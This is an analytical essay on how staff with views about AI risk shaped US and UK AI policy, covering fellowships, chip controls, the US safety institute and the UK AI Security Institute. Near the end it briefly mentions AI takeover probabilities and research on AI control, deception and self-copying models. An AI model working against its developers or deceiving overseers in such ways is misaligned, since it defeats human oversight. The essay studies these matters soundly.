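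Tim Stretton of POGO called the arrangement a conflict of interest. He argued that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has specific policy interests, and should not draft bills or brief members where their backers might gain. He had in mind Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, expected that only a few companies would be able to comply with a licensing regime, which would entrench the leading ones.

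Open Philanthropy replied that it had no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, said that it had received no shares for its grant to OpenAI, and that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden rich companies and so help smaller ones. Moskovitz said any returns from Anthropic would go to his philanthropy. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, said the programme pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen for belief in long-term AI risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices.

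Stretton's charge combines a financial interest with a policy interest, and the two need different evidence. The financial charge holds only if licensing would profit Anthropic or OpenAI and the fellows were advancing it. Politico had no direct evidence that they were. Whether licensing would profit the companies was in dispute even inside the industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Jack Clark of Anthropic had said in June 2023 that he opposed it because it looked like "picking winners".

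The policy version does not depend on anyone making money, since Open Philanthropy openly wanted government to take catastrophic risks seriously. But if wanting a policy disqualifies a sponsor, many older programmes have the same problem. The Geological Society, for example, would struggle to justify paying for a fellow who works on energy. It is unclear whether the House's phrase "direct or indirect benefit" covers seeing a favoured policy adopted.

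Another critic, the former congressman David Skaggs, had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics. He made a more modest objection, asking for full disclosure of where fellows come from. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobbying group paying for foreign policy fellows through a separate foundation. His objection is harder to answer because disclosure would not require anyone to prove a motive. POGO considers fellowships useful to Congress, and Stretton's earlier case for reform, *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, asks for safeguards on them.

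### Export controls and Congress's own hiring

By 2025 the argument had moved from licensing to chip export controls. The Washington Examiner counted Horizon placements in nine Republican congressional offices and six Democratic ones, which suggests the project was not tied to one party. It also found mentions of export controls in Horizon's own profiles of fellows. One fellow had done work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another had worked at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, and studied their effect on combined AI and biological risks. Both received offers to continue in government.

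The newspaper came closest to linking a fellow to a bill with the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in August 2025. The bill would have given American customers priority over foreign ones when buying the most advanced chips. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, and during that time his office and Senator Elizabeth Warren's also wrote joint letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defence act, but the final act left it out. Banks's office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

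The fellow may well have worked on the bill, but a Republican senator who distrusts China did not need a forecast about AI to want more restrictions on chip sales. The US government had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, when Horizon was in its first year, and Banks's collaboration with Warren suggests that many members already shared the concern.

Some of the criticism in 2026 is about Congress itself. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that outside-funded technology fellowships are broadly good, particularly if they persuade skilled people to stay in government, but he asked why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise it could hire. Congress once employed such experts at the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and abolished in the 1990s. The office produced about 750 reports for committees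 and cost $22 million a year at the end. A newer technology team at the Government Accountability Office has grown from 49 people to more than 100, but Kosar does not consider it a full replacement.

Irwin (2026) reported in October, in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, that Moran, a Texas Republican, was recruiting an AI fellow to his personal staff for the Congress that begins in January 2027. No other House member seems to have directly recruited a personal aide to work only on AI. Moran told Irwin that the person assigned to AI in other offices also covers several other subjects. A fellow who works on AI full-time would therefore have little competition from colleagues on technical questions in a typical office, which is the best reason to expect fellows to have influence.

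Legislation can also come before the fellow, as it did in Moran's office. In June 2026 he introduced a bill requiring AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, and the next month he co-sponsored one requiring them to be able to shut their models down. He decided that he needed a specialist only after that. An outsider who saw an AI fellow in his office in 2027 and two AI safety bills on his record could easily conclude that the fellow had inspired the bills.

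Personal staff matter more to a member who doesn't sit on the committees that handle most AI bills. Committee staff hold most of the technical knowledge in the House, and the majority party hires most of them. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so they will choose most of those experts in the new Congress. Fellowship programmes will have to place people with new chairs who have different priorities.

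### What do fellows believe, and where did they learn it?

Nobody appears to have published a survey of what fellows expect AI to do, so the evidence on whether they hold views based on forecasts is indirect.

The best evidence for the critics is a Google document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022. Politico found that it invited applications from people who, like Open Philanthropy, cared about "global catastrophic risks" and the effects of technology over the long run. It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect a particular worldview. By the time Politico looked, Horizon's web page about the fellowship no longer included this language.

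This makes it hard to believe that the first round of selection ignored what applicants cared about. But applicants could care about catastrophic risk without accepting a forecast. They could have studied AI catastrophe for years and concluded that it was very unlikely, or have worried about engineered viruses and had no opinion on AI. Even without screening, people who dismiss the dangers of AI probably don't often apply through a website for effective altruists.

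However, an anonymous person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism. This is weak evidence because the source is anonymous and friendly to the organisation. The newspaper also noted that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. These public essays show that fellows don't all think alike, but they don't show what most fellows think.

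If many fellows do hold views drawn from AI forecasts, Horizon's training is unlikely to be the main cause. It is part-time, lasts about ten weeks and focuses on government procedure and writing. Applicants must already know the technology they plan to work on, so most will have formed some opinion about its future before they arrive. The weekend in Washington and the network of more than 100 fellows and alumni could still change some fellows' views.

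A simple survey could separate the effects of recruitment, selection and training. Suppose, hypothetically, that 25% of all qualified technologists expect human-level AI by 2035, compared with 45% of fellowship applicants, 55% of those who win a fellowship and 60% of the same winners after training. Recruitment would then account for 20 points of the difference, selection for ten and training for five. A programme could cheaply collect the figures for applicants and fellows by asking every applicant the same question and asking fellows again when they finish training.

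Training could have more effect in the programmes for serving staff, who took their jobs for reasons other than AI. An aide on a trip to San Francisco may hear from a company, for the first time, that human-level systems are two years away. If she believes it, she takes a view based on a forecast back to her job drafting her boss's bills. The public argument has been about Horizon, but it might be easier to observe how forecasts change beliefs and reach government among the staff who attend these courses.

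### Has a fellow changed a bill?

Blumenthal's licensing plan is the most promising case, since his fellow came from OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, favoured licences, but the office could also have encountered the idea elsewhere. Altman recommended licensing in May 2023 at a hearing that Blumenthal chaired. A researcher at RAND, a policy research organisation, had also written a detailed licensing proposal and in April claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, according to Politico. Without evidence from inside the office, the plan can't be credited to the fellow, Altman's testimony or the RAND proposal alone, because all three could have introduced the idea within the same few months.

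Fellows' own accounts are more concrete and mostly more modest. Victoria Houed told Roll Call that in 2020, as a TechCongress fellow with the Speaker of the House, she worked on a bill to extend broadband and helped write a report on competition in digital markets. Lars Erik Schonander helped a Senate committee prepare proposals to renew a programme of research grants for small businesses. Both worked on projects that others had already chosen. Houed learned that a member's seniority, committee and place in the leadership matter more than having good ideas, which suggests that a fellow's influence depends heavily on the host.

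The host offices also say that senators decide and fellows assist. They would probably say this even if it were untrue, because no senator wants to seem directed by a temporary aide paid by a billionaire's foundation. Senators probably do decide whether to legislate at all. The offices' account is less convincing for details such as which models a bill covers or what a company must report. Members rarely have firm opinions on those details, and a specialist's expectations about the technology could settle them without anyone else noticing. Comparing successive drafts of a bill would therefore be a better way to find fellows' influence than asking who thought of it.

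### What the programmes count

Programmes publish figures on their fellows' placements and careers. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* comes closest to an outside evaluation of Horizon. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on where to donate, interviewed several current and former fellows and other people in Washington. By then Horizon had placed all of its fellows, more than 50, and everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. All the fellows interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter government, but Founders Pledge thought it was too early to be confident about the effect on their careers. It did not try to measure effects on policy.

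Retention can be high even if a fellowship changes nothing, because people who apply to spend a year in Washington already want to work there, and a selective programme picks the ones most likely to succeed. To learn what the fellowship added, an evaluator would have to follow the strongest applicants Horizon turned down. If 70% of them also had policy jobs three years later, the programme would have added about 20 percentage points instead of 90. The retention figures also cover broad categories of work. Horizon's figure covers "policy and government", and TechCongress's figure, two-thirds of graduates, includes those who go to nonprofits.

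The placement figures show strong demand for fellows. Most Horizon fellows have several offers, and IEEE-USA's *General Information*, a guide to a much older fellowship for engineers, says that openings have always outnumbered fellows. So a fellow probably doesn't displace another expert whom the office would have hired, and the office probably benefits from knowledge it would otherwise lack, whatever the fellow believes about AI in 2030.

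No study appears to have compared the work of similar offices with and without fellows, either for Horizon and TechCongress or for the older science fellowships, although the American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to Congress since 1973. The matching process could provide the comparison, because when a fellow with three offers accepts one, the other two offices wanted the same person at the same time. An evaluator could follow all three and count the AI bills they introduce, the technical questions they ask at hearings and the amendments they draft. Fellows choose the offices where they expect to achieve most, which would exaggerate their effect. Funders and critics would still learn more from this comparison than from another placement rate, and Horizon could begin one with records it probably already keeps.

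## What happened when people with stated expectations about AI took and left senior US posts?

Few fellows have said publicly what they expect from AI, and their hosts decide what they work on. Senior officials have more say over policy, and several have stated their expectations publicly, so they are a better test of whether people bring forecasts into government. Two of Joe Biden's appointees expected rapid progress or serious danger. Several of Donald Trump's AI advisers expected neither, or expected rapid progress but opposed most regulation.

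### Ben Buchanan and the chip controls

Buchanan, a Georgetown University scholar of cyber operations, joined the White House in 2021 and became its special adviser on AI. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he said the strongest technical signal behind his outlook was a 2020 paper on "scaling laws" by Dario Amodei and colleagues, several of whom later founded Anthropic. They found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly, by about a tenth for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train it. If the pattern held, anyone could project how much better future models would be at prediction, and a country that controlled the chips would have leverage over progress. OpenAI's GPT-3 model came out a few months later and strengthened his conviction. That summer he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should worry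 less about data and more about computing power.

He arrived in government with that belief and found four colleagues who shared it. They took the case for restricting chip sales to Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, when covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine occupied most of his attention. The controls came into force in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Buchanan's exposure, belief and access are therefore unusually well documented, but it is harder to say what his belief changed. He told ChinaTalk that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies", and that the administration had justified them by the chips' usefulness for nuclear weapons and code-breaking. The forecast probably gave the group a reason to persist through more than a year of argument between departments, though it may have made no difference. The military uses gave officials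 with no opinion about AI a reason to agree.

A national commission on AI had reached similar conclusions in March 2021, when it recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. But it was not a fully independent source, because its members included Jason Matheny, who hired Buchanan into the White House.

Sullivan backed the group, but Buchanan wanted stricter rules on chipmaking machines than the ones adopted, and earlier limits on the fast memory that AI chips need. He accepts that someone in Sullivan's job had to balance other concerns. At one meeting, a colleague called him "Professor Buchanan" and said that he had worked out the theory, but that they were there to deal with practice.

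In March 2025, a few weeks after leaving office, Buchanan discussed the approach of AGI with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*. Klein said that people in AI companies and government kept telling him it would arrive within two or three years. Buchanan doubted that AI would be able to do almost any mental task within about four years, but he expected something close to that. He said Biden's team had been laying a foundation for something that would arrive after they left. Klein complained that people who predict such a large change become vague when he asks what government should do about it. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed that AGI would matter a great deal but objected that Klein was much too certain it was imminent.

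The episode's title, "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", is an overstatement. Buchanan was one former official giving his own expectation, and people can believe that computing power matters without expecting AGI by a particular date.

Critics have offered a financial explanation for the controls. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports on documents that confirm Matheny brought Buchanan in under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, with the government reimbursing Georgetown for his salary. The Georgetown centre where both men had worked received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic later urged Trump to keep the controls. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to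 Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper warned that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan's record fits that pattern, since he published his argument about computing power before Anthropic existed.

### Paul Christiano's numbers

Christiano is a different kind of case because he was a forecaster before he became an official. He ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, which worked on making models do what people intend, and then founded a research nonprofit. In April 2023 he published a set of probabilities:

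| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% |
| Most people die within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within those ten years | 46% |

The outcomes overlap. The 46% consists of the 22% for takeover, 9% for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other lasting mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia. Christiano warned that his answers varied from day to day and that readers should treat the figures as having half a significant digit. He said only one estimate had much to do with his work, a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over. In a discussion of the post, he put that chance at about 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent it, though he thought "no effort" was hard to define. If those figures are right, people working on the problem could greatly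 reduce the risk.

A year later the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, he was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, chiefly for abilities that affect national security, and contribute to guidance on reducing risks. The announcement described his technical work but not his estimates.

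SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) called Paul Christiano an "AI 'doomer'" who had once predicted a 50% chance that AI would end in doom for humanity. Christiano had given a similar figure in an interview, but his "doom" included futures in which most people survive. A reader who took the figure to mean extinction would have more than doubled his estimate of that risk.

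His post gave him little power to act on any of these numbers. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, reported that the US institute had $10 million, about a dozen staff and no regulatory powers. It could test a model only if the company let it, and it couldn't stop a release. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access in August 2024, and it tested models from both before the end of the year. Biden's administration had announced the institute five months before hiring Christiano, and Britain's equivalent was already testing models, so some testing would almost certainly have happened without him. If he had an effect, it was probably on which abilities the institute tested for and how well.

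### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the government when they trained very powerful models and to share the results of safety tests. In December, Politico reported that researchers at RAND, the policy research organisation, had been "a driving force" behind the reporting requirements (reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, 2023). According to a letter from Senator Ted Cruz to Matheny, who had become RAND's chief executive in 2022, Politico also reported that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the requirements (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

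RAND has described a smaller role. According to Cruz, its spokesperson said it had made initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND also replied, in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), that it exists to do research and share it with policymakers. In 2025 it told Fox News, in *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that its researchers had provided technical expertise when policymakers asked for it. These answers can all be true alongside Politico's report, since officials could have asked for analysis and received draft text without Matheny writing any of it.

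Cruz also argued that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee that September. Cruz was attacking both RAND and the order, so his comparison deserves some caution. Alstott testified less than six weeks before Biden signed the order, when much of the text probably already existed. The overlap may mean that the White House took RAND's advice, or that Alstott recommended what RAND had already helped to draft.

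Like Horizon, RAND received money from Open Philanthropy, which gave it more than $15 million in 2023. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records $10.5 million of this as a gift that Matheny could spend as he chose. He put it towards policy training, RAND's graduate school, a China research centre and studies of emerging technology. The gift came in October, too late to have paid for much of the drafting.

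The White House did not need RAND to become worried about AI either. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed, describes him starting to think in the spring of 2023 that the public might not be worried enough. Reed, who was in charge of Biden's AI strategy, invited in Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and two of Harris's colleagues. Reed's alarm could explain the size of the order, and RAND's expertise could explain the details of one section. But Buchanan was also working on AI in the White House by then and had long believed that computing power was the thing to watch. A rule that tracks models by the computing power used to train them could have come from him as easily as from RAND.

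### Three rival expectations under Trump

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025. In August, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said those narratives predicted that one model would improve itself until it left every rival behind, but the leading models had turned out to perform similarly. The same month Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI and former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved.

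These are forecasts too, and they bear on policy as directly as Buchanan's. If one company or country could pull far ahead within months, selling chips to a rival would be reckless. If progress is gradual and no lead lasts, it matters more that the world builds on American technology, and tight controls may only send customers to Chinese suppliers. Krishnan measured success in the AI race largely by market share. Both men cited what they had seen models do as their reason, so neither appears to have taken his view from a published forecast.

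Dean Ball is hard to classify as either worried or unworried about AI. A policy researcher and critic of broad AI regulation, he joined the White House science office in April 2025, was the main staff drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan and left in August. That December he told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that some form of superintelligence would very likely arrive within 20 years and that AI-assisted bioweapons were a real threat, but he still opposed most regulation for the time being. He said this after leaving, so it is imperfect evidence of what he believed while drafting the plan. But the plan contains a similar mix of positions. It calls for cutting red tape and promoting open models, and also for government testing of advanced models for national security risks and screening of synthetic DNA orders.

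A fourth official, Michael Kratsios, directs the White House science office. Mathews (2025) reported in *Trump's tech and science policy chief* that Kratsios accused the Biden administration of leading with a "spirit of fear" in his first public remarks after confirmation.

All of them had access. Fortune (2025) reported that Trump's January order gave a small group of officials, including Sacks, 180 days to produce the action plan. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) later described Sacks and Krishnan as key architects of the administration's AI agenda. Sacks and Krishnan were also pushing in a direction Trump already favoured, whereas Buchanan's group had to win attention for AI in 2021, when few in government cared about it.

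### What survived the change of president

According to Pirate Wires, nearly all of Biden's AI advisers had left government by early 2025, mostly for universities and think tanks and in some cases for AI companies. If policies depended on the expectations of the people who had pushed for them, these advisers' policies should have weakened after they left, but the policies fared differently from one another.

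| Biden-era policy | What Trump's administration did |
|---|---|
| 2023 executive order, including the reporting requirements | Trump revoked it on his first day |
| Rules for federal agencies' own use of AI | Replaced them in April 2025, but kept checks on high-impact uses |
| Chip controls on China, from October 2022 | Kept the system, but later allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip the controls had blocked |
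| Worldwide limits on chip exports, from January 2025 | Rescinded them in May 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute | Renamed it and narrowed its mission, but kept its testing |

Trump rescinded the chip export rule that Biden issued in his last days in office, which was much broader than the China controls. The two are easy to confuse in the Washington Examiner's report, which describes Buchanan's part in the China controls and shortly afterwards says Trump "rescinded the rule restricting chip exports".

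The repeal of the executive order is weaker evidence for the influence of personnel than it appears, because the Republican platform promised it in July 2024, five months before Trump chose Sacks. According to Fortune, the White House said the order placed unnecessary burdens on companies and threatened American technological leadership. That objection doesn't depend on when an official expects AGI.

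The China controls outlasted all five officials who had pushed for them. That fits Buchanan's claim that the case for the controls never depended on AGI, but it also fits the controls' support in both parties and a president's reluctance to look soft on China. The president, the governing party and the advisers all changed in the same week, so nobody can tell from this one handover which of the three mattered. Studies of staff moves in other fields avoid this problem by following many people who moved at different times.

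### From safety institute to standards centre

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. In a statement quoted by The Daily Signal, he said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", but he also told the centre to make sure AI systems remained secure to national security standards. The centre continued to test models, and by May 2026 it had added Google, Microsoft and xAI to the companies that let it evaluate models before release. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations.

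Its leadership was less settled. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that in April 2026 the administration planned to put Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in charge and then changed its mind. She first wrote that Burns would leave the centre altogether, but a correction withdrew that claim.

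A lack of money has probably constrained the centre as much as the choice of its director. In January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it, along with $55 million for NIST's other AI work, according to Fortune (2026). An analysis by the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, still found it underfunded compared with similar bodies abroad.

### Did events move policy more than people did?

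In the spring of 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model whose hacking skills alarmed security officials. Fortune reported that by early May, largely because of national security worries, the administration was taking up forms of oversight it had once rejected. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was studying a possible executive order. In June Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which withdrew its Fable and Mythos models as a result. Axios wrote that the controls could grow into licensing for other AI companies.

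This is a cleaner comparison than the 2025 handover because the president and party stayed the same, but the advisers changed. Fortune was already calling Sacks the "former" AI czar in May, and Axios reported in June that he had stepped back from daily work and that Krishnan was preparing to leave. An observer who thinks forecasts influence government through the people in office could say that oversight returned because its opponents had gone.

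Lutnick is the best evidence against that reading. He was commerce secretary when he promised innovators freedom from limiting standards, and he still held the post a year later when he restricted Anthropic's models. A change of staff can't explain his shift unless new colleagues persuaded him. It is more likely that Mythos showed officials dangerous capabilities that had previously only been forecast.

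A less flattering explanation is that Commerce's restrictions grew out of the government's feud with Anthropic. In February, the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it refused to drop contract terms that barred using its model for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, noted that the later restrictions had raised questions about the feud's role. If it did play a part, Lutnick's action is weak evidence of what he expected from AI. But the feud doesn't explain why Commerce's AI centre was signing testing agreements with other companies, so concern about new models probably contributed too.

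Trump does not always respond to warnings about AI in the same way. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei gave prominent public warnings about AI, and Trump quickly rejected the idea of an international slowdown.

### The attacks on effective altruism

That month the Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, accused it of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, interprets the campaign as an attempt to discredit public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. The Pentagon also had a motive in its dispute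 with Anthropic over the company's contract.

Accusations of infiltration date back to at least 2024, when The Federalist described Christiano's appointment as part of an Open Philanthropy-funded "pipeline" into Biden's administration. In 2025 a former defence official told Fox News that Matheny was deliberately placing people who shared his "AI-doomerism worldview". The story drew on a 2017 speech in which Matheny told effective altruists that government jobs offered "low-hanging fruit" and that even fairly junior posts could carry great influence.

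Matheny's speech is good evidence that he wanted effective altruists to work in government. He gave no date for AGI or probability of catastrophe in it, and it can't show what anyone hired later believed. RAND told Fox News that he wanted talented young people to enter public service, considered a wide range of views essential and did not approach AI mainly as an existential threat. Others have called the 2026 campaign a distraction from growing public concern, and some worry that it could break up the cross-party agreement on AI rules that was quietly forming.

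Visibility is a disadvantage for a network like this one. Once opponents have a name for it, they can apply that name to anyone who has worked for an employer associated with it, which gives officials a reason not to hire that person. Burns may have lost the director's job for that reason, though one reversed decision is weak evidence, and the administration had other reasons to be wary of Anthropic. Buchanan and Matheny had already left government when the campaign began, so it did not cause their departures.

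The campaign doesn't appear to have reduced the public's fear of AI. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and reports that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the attacks started. The attacks may have spread the idea they were meant to discredit, but that year's new models could have raised concern on their own.

Effective altruists may have lost standing within government while some of the policies they favoured gained support. Trump's officials have condemned the movement but expanded the pre-release testing that Christiano was hired to design. They could do both because the case for testing no longer depended on forecasts of catastrophe, since even an official who thinks AGI is a fantasy can want to know whether a model can hack into a power station.

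## How far did hiring shape the UK AI Security Institute?

The UK AI Security Institute is a research body inside the British government, founded under its science department. Its staff test advanced AI models, often before companies release them, and tell ministers what they find. By mid-2026 it reported having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, far more than its US counterpart has had. Many of its early recruits came from AI companies and safety nonprofits.

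If people can bring their expectations about AI into government, we should see it at the UK AI Security Institute, because ministers hired dozens of specialists and let them run it. The order of events only partly supports the simple account, in which worried researchers joined the government and made it worry about the same things.

### From taskforce to institute

The government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million in funding, Computer Weekly reported. A ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website described its original purpose as helping the country adopt the next generation of safe AI. According to BusinessCloud, its mission included finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own capabilities, which had little to do with catastrophe. By September, safety work had become the priority, and ministers renamed the body the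 Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its role in evaluating the risks of the most advanced systems.

The timing of Ian Hogarth's appointment is weak evidence that he caused the shift, because the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had already acted. Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June, between those two dates. Earlier that month, Sunak had announced a global summit on AI safety and a promise from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI to give the government access to their models. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called its mission one "given to us by the Prime Minister".

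Hiring may have mattered most at that earlier stage, through the people who advised ministers. Nitarshan Rajkumar paused a PhD to join the science department in April 2023. Hogarth found on arrival that Rajkumar was its only specialist in the most advanced models, and wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" the government's investment in safety. Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur who advised Sunak on AI, led the work on both the summit and the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Neither man's advice to ministers is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they changed Sunak's mind or carried out what he already wanted.

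The taskforce's researchers opened the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 with demonstrations of what AI systems could do. Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, then made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) describes this as doubling down on a bet. The researchers had therefore helped to make the case for their own institution, though the ministers made the decision.

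### What the senior hires expected from AI

In April 2023, two months before he took the job, Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slowdown in the race to build "God-like AI". He recalled asking a machine-learning researcher how far off such a system was and being told that it could arrive at any time from then on. He also reported that other estimates ran from a decade to half a century or more. Hogarth is therefore one of the few officials who can be shown to have heard a forecast and taken it seriously before joining the government.

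The government did not adopt Hogarth's main proposal, however, which was to allow the riskiest research only inside a secure facility under government control. The institute he went on to chair tests models that companies build themselves, and has no power to stop a release. Sunak may have appointed him because they shared a concern. If so, his essay helped him get the job but did not determine what the job involved.

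Hogarth's first recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and three organisations devoted largely to AI safety: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He measured progress by adding up the team's years of experience with the most advanced AI. The total rose from three years to more than 50 in 11 weeks, and reached 168 by January 2024. It is a good measure of expertise, but it doesn't show when any of these people expected human-level AI, and most of them had made no public prediction.

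Geoffrey Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the institute in April 2024. In his essay *Why I joined AISI*, published that October, he gave two reasons for the move. First, he thought safety research was progressing too slowly relative to AI, and that every known safety technique still had important milestones to pass before anyone could rely on it. Second, he thought he could do more in government, where few senior researchers were working on how companies and countries might coordinate to reduce risk. All but one of the many people he asked for advice thought the institute was the better choice.

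TIME's *Geoffrey Irving* traces Irving's outlook to his eight years in industry, where he saw capabilities advance faster than the methods for controlling them, rather than to a published forecast. His view was about relative speed, and he attached no date to it in the essay. In 80,000 Hours' *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* (2026), an interview recorded in June 2026 after he had left, he said superintelligence could arrive within two to three years but might take 10 to 20. That is weak evidence of what he expected in 2024, since AI had advanced a great deal in between.

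Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI before joining the institute, and became its chief technology officer in May 2024. Her doctoral thesis was about who would govern AI, and she does not seem to have published a dated forecast. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience who had worked with DeepMind since its early days, joined to lead research on AI's effects on society. His best-known published view on AI risk is a criticism of how other researchers study it.

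Two early appointments did not last. David Krueger, a Cambridge machine-learning researcher, left after six months to return to academic work and advocacy on AI safety. Rumman Chowdhury, known for her work on algorithmic bias, was announced as a research director in October 2023, but by February she and the institute had agreed to find other ways of working together. If she had stayed, the institute might have paid more attention to bias, though Hogarth gave only her other projects as a reason for the change.

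### From staff to agenda

If the senior researchers chose the institute's agenda, the agenda should have changed after they arrived. Comparing the risks the institute named at different times is a rough way to check this.

| Date | Risks named or tested | Senior staff at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023, first progress report | Cyber attacks and biological threats | Hogarth, 11 weeks into the job |
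| February 2024, third progress report | Chemical and biological misuse, cyber misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems, weak safeguards | Leung in post; Irving and Summerfield just announced |
| May 2024, first published test results | Cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, and safeguards | Irving, about a month into the job |
| July 2025, job advertisements | Criminal misuse | Irving, Summerfield and Leung all in post |

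Cyber and biological risks were on the list before Irving or Summerfield arrived, and Britain's security agencies would probably have put them there anyway. Three of the first seven members of the taskforce's advisory board held national security posts, one of them as director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Two others, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, were AI researchers.

The institute's focus on autonomy more likely came from the researchers. By February 2024 it planned to test whether AI systems could copy themselves, deceive people or build more powerful models. These questions had been common among AI safety researchers for years but were much less familiar to security officials. One of the taskforce's first partners, the nonprofit ARC Evals, had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for the ability to copy themselves and acquire resources. In October 2023, *Second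 progress report* (Hogarth, 2023) listed deceptive behaviour among the partners' subjects, alongside biosecurity and cybersecurity.

Irving's is the clearest case of a recruit changing the agenda. While he was deciding whether to join, he asked what he would do if others were already running the evaluations. Someone asked what he thought, and he wrote a long list on the whiteboard. Soon after he started, the institute set up a team to work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument for a weak model can be that it lacks the ability to do serious harm, but the developer of a stronger one has to argue that it will behave as intended, or that other safeguards will hold if it doesn't.

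That team later split into several. One line of work, AI control, is about how a developer could prevent harm from a model that might be working against it. No company had such defences in place at first, so the researchers played games in which one side designed defences and the other attacked them. Another line of work is alignment, Christiano's field at OpenAI. By February 2026 the institute and its partners had raised £27 million for outside alignment research and chosen 60 projects. This growth probably depended on the people hired to lead it, since ministers had asked for tests of dangerous abilities and were unlikely to have thought of safety cases themselves.

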